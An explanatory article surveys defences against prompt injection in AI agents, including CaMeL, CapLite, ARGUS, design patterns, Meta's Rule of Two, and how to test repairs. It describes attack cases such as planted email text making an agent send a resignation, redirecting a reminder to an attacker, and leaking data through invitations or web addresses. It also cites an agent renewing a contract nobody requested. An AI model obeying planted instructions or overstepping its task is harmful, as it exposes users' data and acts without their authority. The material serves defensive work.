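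In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OpenAI both published doubts that developers can fully prevent prompt injection. David C sets out the NCSC's reasoning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this completely by passing their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He recommends reducing its likelihood and impact, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

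Two weeks later, OpenAI took a similar view of its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an automated attacker, which found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The company then trained the agent against such attacks, and it expects repeated rounds of this to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

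The argument that browser-based prompt injection can be eliminated came in July 2026, with Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result required auto mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without it, Opus 5 had the 3.7% attack success rate given in Anthropic's July card, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93%.

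One of auto mode's two layers acts after the model has already chosen a dangerous action, so containment was part of the reason no attack succeeded in the 129 tasks. By the Wilson formula, that result is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.9% on new tasks. In September, a few browser attacks did get past auto mode when the model was Claude Fable 5.

Simon Willison (2025) argues that even a low rate of successful attacks isn't good enough, and he compares the problem with attacks on databases. Correctly written queries protect a database every time, and a programmer who makes a mistake can correct it and regain full protection. If the method worked only 99% of the time, no service that relied on such databases would be safe. This standard suits a database that anyone can attack thousands of times an hour. An outsider who emails one person's assistant gets far fewer tries, so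 a low rate reduces the number of victims, but it doesn't limit the damage from an attack that succeeds.

Later publications have continued to favour containment. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* advised companies to assume that anything an agent reads is untrustworthy, and to prevent such text from authorising important actions by itself. In October, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that GPT-5.5 had resisted all 949 attacks in their benchmark with no added defence. They warned against taking this as evidence of general robustness, because stronger attacks adapted to the model might still work.

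### Planning before reading

One way to limit the harm from a misled model is to set the model's actions before it processes any text an outsider could have written. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but outside text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without receiving the summary itself.

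*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The quarantined model has to find the address, and planted text in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the reminder to the attacker.

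Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds a way to track data. It would handle the request about Bob like this:

1. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the interpreter records that the address came from the email.
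4. Before the reminder goes out, a policy written in code checks the recipient. If the address is on a trusted list, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The guarantee has two parts. The first, which security engineers call control-flow integrity, concerns the choice of actions. If u is the user's request and e is the trusted description of the tools, then

plan = P(u, e)

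actions taken ∈ paths(plan)

where P is the privileged model and paths(plan) is the set of all sequences of tool calls that the program allows. Outside text doesn't appear in the first line, so it can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. It can still affect which path the program takes. If the program says to accept a meeting when the invitation is urgent, an outsider can call the invitation urgent.

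The second part covers the values that go into each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it, and a policy uses that record to allow or refuse the call. The protection therefore depends on the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so text that the user pastes into the request gets the user's authority. Nor does it ensure that the quarantined model's output is accurate, so a planted sentence can still distort a summary that the user reads.

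CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, just before the call runs. It therefore has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as Nikolaou and colleagues' example that a security team must resolve or escalate every incident before an agent finishes. An agent may also do hours of work before a policy blocks its last step because an approval is missing. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs, and sends the planner an explanation when the program breaks a rule.

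### The cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used in many of the tests so far, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office work, team messaging, banking and travel. It combines them with attackers' goals to make 949 attacked tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used it to compare CaMeL with four other defences on 15 open models, most of them small. The comparison counted only attacks whose goal needed a tool call, which left 13,935 attacked runs for each defence.

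| Defence | What decides which actions may run | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 (16.7%) | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions written by the agent's model | 676 (4.9%) | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A tool plan written by the agent's model | 435 (3.1%) | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and checklist written by the agent's model | 214 (1.5%) | 35.7% | 28,100 |
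| CaMeL | A program written by the agent's model, with policies written by people | 20 (0.14%) | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Fixed rules in code | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents with CaMeL completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. Small models often couldn't write a program that ran. One model failed in 68% of its runs, and a failed program can't carry out an attack or complete the user's task.

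CaMeL reduces task success less with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off the policies, so these figures leave out any work lost when a policy refuses a call or waits for the user. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with the older GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because the model has to rewrite programs that fail.

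The results for Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT show a risk in letting the agent's model write its own permissions. Attacks got through Progent on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate with Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because larger models followed injections more readily and the permissions they wrote didn't offset this.

CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, takes that job away from the model. The model lists every action that changes something before it reads any outside text. Let W(q) be that list for a request q, and let G(q) be the set of values that the request states, such as names and amounts. An action w with recipient, amount or other sensitive details a₁, …, aₙ may run only if

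w ∈ W(q) and a₁, …, aₙ ∈ G(q)

or if the user confirms any detail that the request left out. An outsider therefore can't add a payment or redirect one to an account that the user never mentioned, however badly planted text misleads the model. The body of a message has no such protection, and neither does the agent's final answer. CapLite also completes only about half as many harmless tasks as an undefended agent, mostly because small models plan badly when they can't see the data.

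CaMeL's guarantee doesn't extend to a team of agents, even if every agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a lead agent to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. Planted text in the database survived into the summary, which the lead agent included in its request to a third agent that handled messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The same loss of provenance occurs when a harness delegates work.

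Their repair, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool result. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered task success by a further 3.2 percentage points.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

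Few operators need an agent that can attempt any task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs for agents with a specific job. All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

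| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Reacting to what an action finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading | Change the contents of a planned action, such as an email's text | Changing course after reading |
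| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer for its own document | Open-ended comparison of documents |
| Dual model | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Distort what the quarantined model returns | A planner that understands the content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change values inside the program | Tasks that the model can't program in advance |
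| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the step before the removal | Replies that refer back to the request |

A firm could use map-reduce to collect the month's invoices from a folder. One model checks whether each file is an invoice and can answer only yes or no. A second model then emails the selected files to the accounts department. At worst, a planted file is wrongly counted as an invoice, and anyone who can add a file could achieve that with a fake invoice.

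Unlike the other defences, context minimisation mainly protects against the user's message. That message can carry an outsider's attack when the user pastes in text written by a stranger.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for an existing product. It considers three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
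- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

In any one session, an agent may have two of these without supervision. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also covers changes such as deleting a file, which can do harm without leaking anything.

The rule is easy to misapply. Meta's example of removing A is an email agent that reads only messages from trusted senders, but a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email. Removing B helps only if the agent has nothing valuable left to damage, so Meta's example runs in a test environment. The rule also doesn't cover false information in the agent's answers. Meta presents the rule as a way to reduce the worst outcomes, for use alongside ordinary security measures.

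### Checks before an action takes effect

Some requests leave out details that the agent has to read elsewhere. If the user says "pay my latest electricity bill", the agent must get the amount and the account from the bill. Under a rule that allows only values from the user's request, the agent would have to stop and ask for them. Approving the payment tool in advance wouldn't protect the user, because a planted line in the bill could lead the agent to request a second payment with the same tool.

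Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, built a defence for this case, published in May 2026. It lets outside text supply missing details, but checks where each detail came from before the agent changes anything:

1. ARGUS derives three limits from the user's request, which later text can't change.
2. As the agent reads, ARGUS records each text and the action that fetched it. It divides the text into passages and marks any that nothing trustworthy supports.
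3. When the agent proposes a payment or another change, ARGUS traces each detail back to the passages it came from.
4. If a detail depends on a marked passage, ARGUS checks whether the unmarked passages would be enough to support it.
5. ARGUS compares the whole action with the three limits, then either allows it or blocks it and explains what the agent should verify.

The researchers tested ARGUS on 320 attacks written to fit their surroundings, with GPT-4o mini as both the agent and the checker. Attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time without ARGUS and 3.8% with it. The agent completed 87.5% of harmless tasks with ARGUS, down from 92.5% without it, and used 24% more tokens. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 38.1% to 5.0%. Another defence, MELON, allowed fewer attacks on the researchers' benchmark (1.6%), but agents using it completed only 65% of harmless tasks.

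The researchers then gave attackers the full design and a record of how ARGUS had handled each attack, and the attack success rate rose to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from attacks that passed through a handover between agents, where successes rose from one in 40 to six in 40. Each attacker submitted only one rewritten text per case, so the test doesn't show how ARGUS would do against hundreds of revisions. ARGUS relies on a language model to judge passages, and persuasive text can mislead that model too. CaMeL and CapLite make their final decision in ordinary code, so they offer firmer protection on the tasks they can handle.

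Blocking the harm doesn't always let the agent finish the user's task. Agents under attack completed 34.1% of users' tasks with ARGUS on and 38.4% without it.

### Permissions, ways out and approvals

An operator can add most of the remaining limits to an existing product without redesigning the agent. The first is narrow permissions. David C relays a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. *Conflux* has a similar rule.

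A credential, such as a password or access key, usually permits more than a task requires. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover one task, along with a separate check by the system that would carry out the action. For example, a payment system should enforce its own threshold, and a code repository should refuse unapproved changes. If something goes wrong, the operator has to stop the agent and also cancel its credentials, because another service may still accept a key the agent has already obtained.

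Limits on outgoing data have to cover every route the data could take. A web request can carry private data in its address, so even a tool that only reads pages can leak it. Meta suggests letting an agent open only addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones the agent composed. New features can also make a complete set of limits incomplete. The ReLeak attacks on Copilot, for example, used features that Microsoft had added after the limits.

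User confirmation can stop what the other limits miss, if the user pays attention. Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start saying yes to everything, and notes that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and Meta describe the same risk, but none of them measures how often it happens. Even an attentive user could miss private data that an agent hides in an email as characters that don't appear on the screen.

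The operator can make approval more useful by asking for it less often and giving the user more detail each time. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data would go. A request such as "Send the March contract to an address you have never used" gives the user something to check, unlike "Allow email tool?" A second model can take over routine approvals, though He and colleagues found that such models misjudge requests when the harness fails to keep track of who made them.

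Stored memory needs the same limits. ARGUS starts a new record for each session, so it can trace an old memory back to an email only if the memory system has saved where each entry came from. With that information, the harness can let a remembered preference affect the style of a reply but block the use of a bank account number from any entry that began as outside text.

### An email assistant with one capability removed at a time

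Suppose a small joinery firm gives its office manager an email assistant. The assistant can read all incoming mail, search old mail, send messages to anyone, delete messages, open links and keep notes between sessions. A stranger's email could make it send out a client's contract, delete a complaint or save a false note about a supplier.

The table shows what happens if the firm removes one capability and keeps all the others.

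| Capability removed | Harm that becomes impossible | Harm that only becomes rarer | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from unlisted senders | A stranger's email reaches the model directly | A stranger's words mislead it after a colleague forwards them | Handling enquiries from new customers |
| Searching old mail | It leaks old messages that aren't part of the current conversation | It writes a convincing fake message, which often needs private details | Answers based on past correspondence |
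| Sending mail (it can only write drafts) | An email goes out without a person sending it | The manager sends a harmful draft without reading it closely | Replies while the manager is away |
| Sending to addresses the manager hasn't approved | It emails private data to an unapproved address | Data leaks by email, since the attacker now needs access to an approved mailbox | Immediate replies to new customers |
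| Opening links and loading images | Private data leaves in a web address that the assistant opens | Data leaks at all, since email is still a way out | Checking deliveries and bookings |
| Deleting mail | The assistant destroys a message | The manager misses a message, since a summary can still leave it out | Clearing out newsletters |
| Keeping notes between sessions | A planted note affects a later session | The same mistake recurs, since the assistant may find the same email again | Remembering the manager's preferences |

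The second column holds only if ordinary software enforces the limit and no other tool has the same effect. For instance, an assistant that has lost its email-sending tool but can still create calendar invitations can leak a client's details by putting them in an invitation's description and inviting a stranger.

None of the rows protects the manager from false information. A supplier who gives the wrong delivery date will mislead the assistant in all seven cases, unless the firm has removed that supplier from the list of approved senders.

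Under the Rule of Two, the first row removes property A and the second removes most of B. To remove C, the firm would have to give up sending, opening links, deleting and probably keeping notes, because each of these changes something or contacts the outside.

Splitting the work into two sessions would let the assistant still do more of it. In the morning session, the assistant reads everything and writes a summary, but can't send, delete, save or open anything. The manager then picks a message to answer, and a new session opens with only that message and the manager's instruction. This session can write only to the message's sender.

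That still leaves one serious gap. If the sender is the attacker, a reply to the approved address could include another client's prices. The firm can prevent this by limiting the search tool in the second session to past correspondence with that sender. The manager can then no longer say "answer everything in my inbox", and has to look up details from other clients' files by hand.

### Confirming a repair

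Blocking the wording of a known attack is a weak repair. David C warns against filters for known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Removing a capability works regardless of wording. The operator needs a different test for each kind of repair.

The operator can test a removed capability without running the model. A tester sends the forbidden request straight to the tool, as if the model had been completely misled, and checks that the system refuses it. For the joinery firm, the tester would try to email an unapproved address, then try the same through a calendar invitation, a shared document and a web link. Each attempt either gets through or doesn't, so the tester doesn't need hundreds of runs to estimate a rate. OpenAI also recommends testing tools in combination, since a tool that reads private data and one that sends messages may each look safe alone.

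If the repair depends on the model's judgement, as with new training, a warning or a detector, the operator has to measure how often attacks still succeed. The tester should first reproduce the original attack on the old version to check that the test works. The attacks on the repaired version should vary in technique, input channel and intended harm, and some should contain false information without any instruction.

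The test should also include ordinary work. In the AgentDojo comparison by Xu and colleagues, no attack succeeded against four of the models using DRIFT, but those models completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks.

Logs can provide further evidence. Xu and colleagues used a separate program to work out from each user's request what CapLite should have allowed, and compared this with what the agent did. They found no violations in 25,452 runs. This kind of check can reveal a forbidden action even if nobody had planned an attack to cause it. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so a series of refused tool calls in a live system may be an early sign of an attack.

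The operator then has to repeat the tests whenever the model, a tool or an input changes. A new model may follow planted text more readily, as the larger Qwen3 models did with Progent. An update may give a read-only tool the ability to write, so OpenAI advises keeping new functions switched off until someone has reviewed them. Inputs can also change without any new software. If the joinery firm starts copying website enquiries into the shared mailbox, a message that appears to come from the firm's own address may contain a stranger's words, and a filter set to accept that address will let it through.
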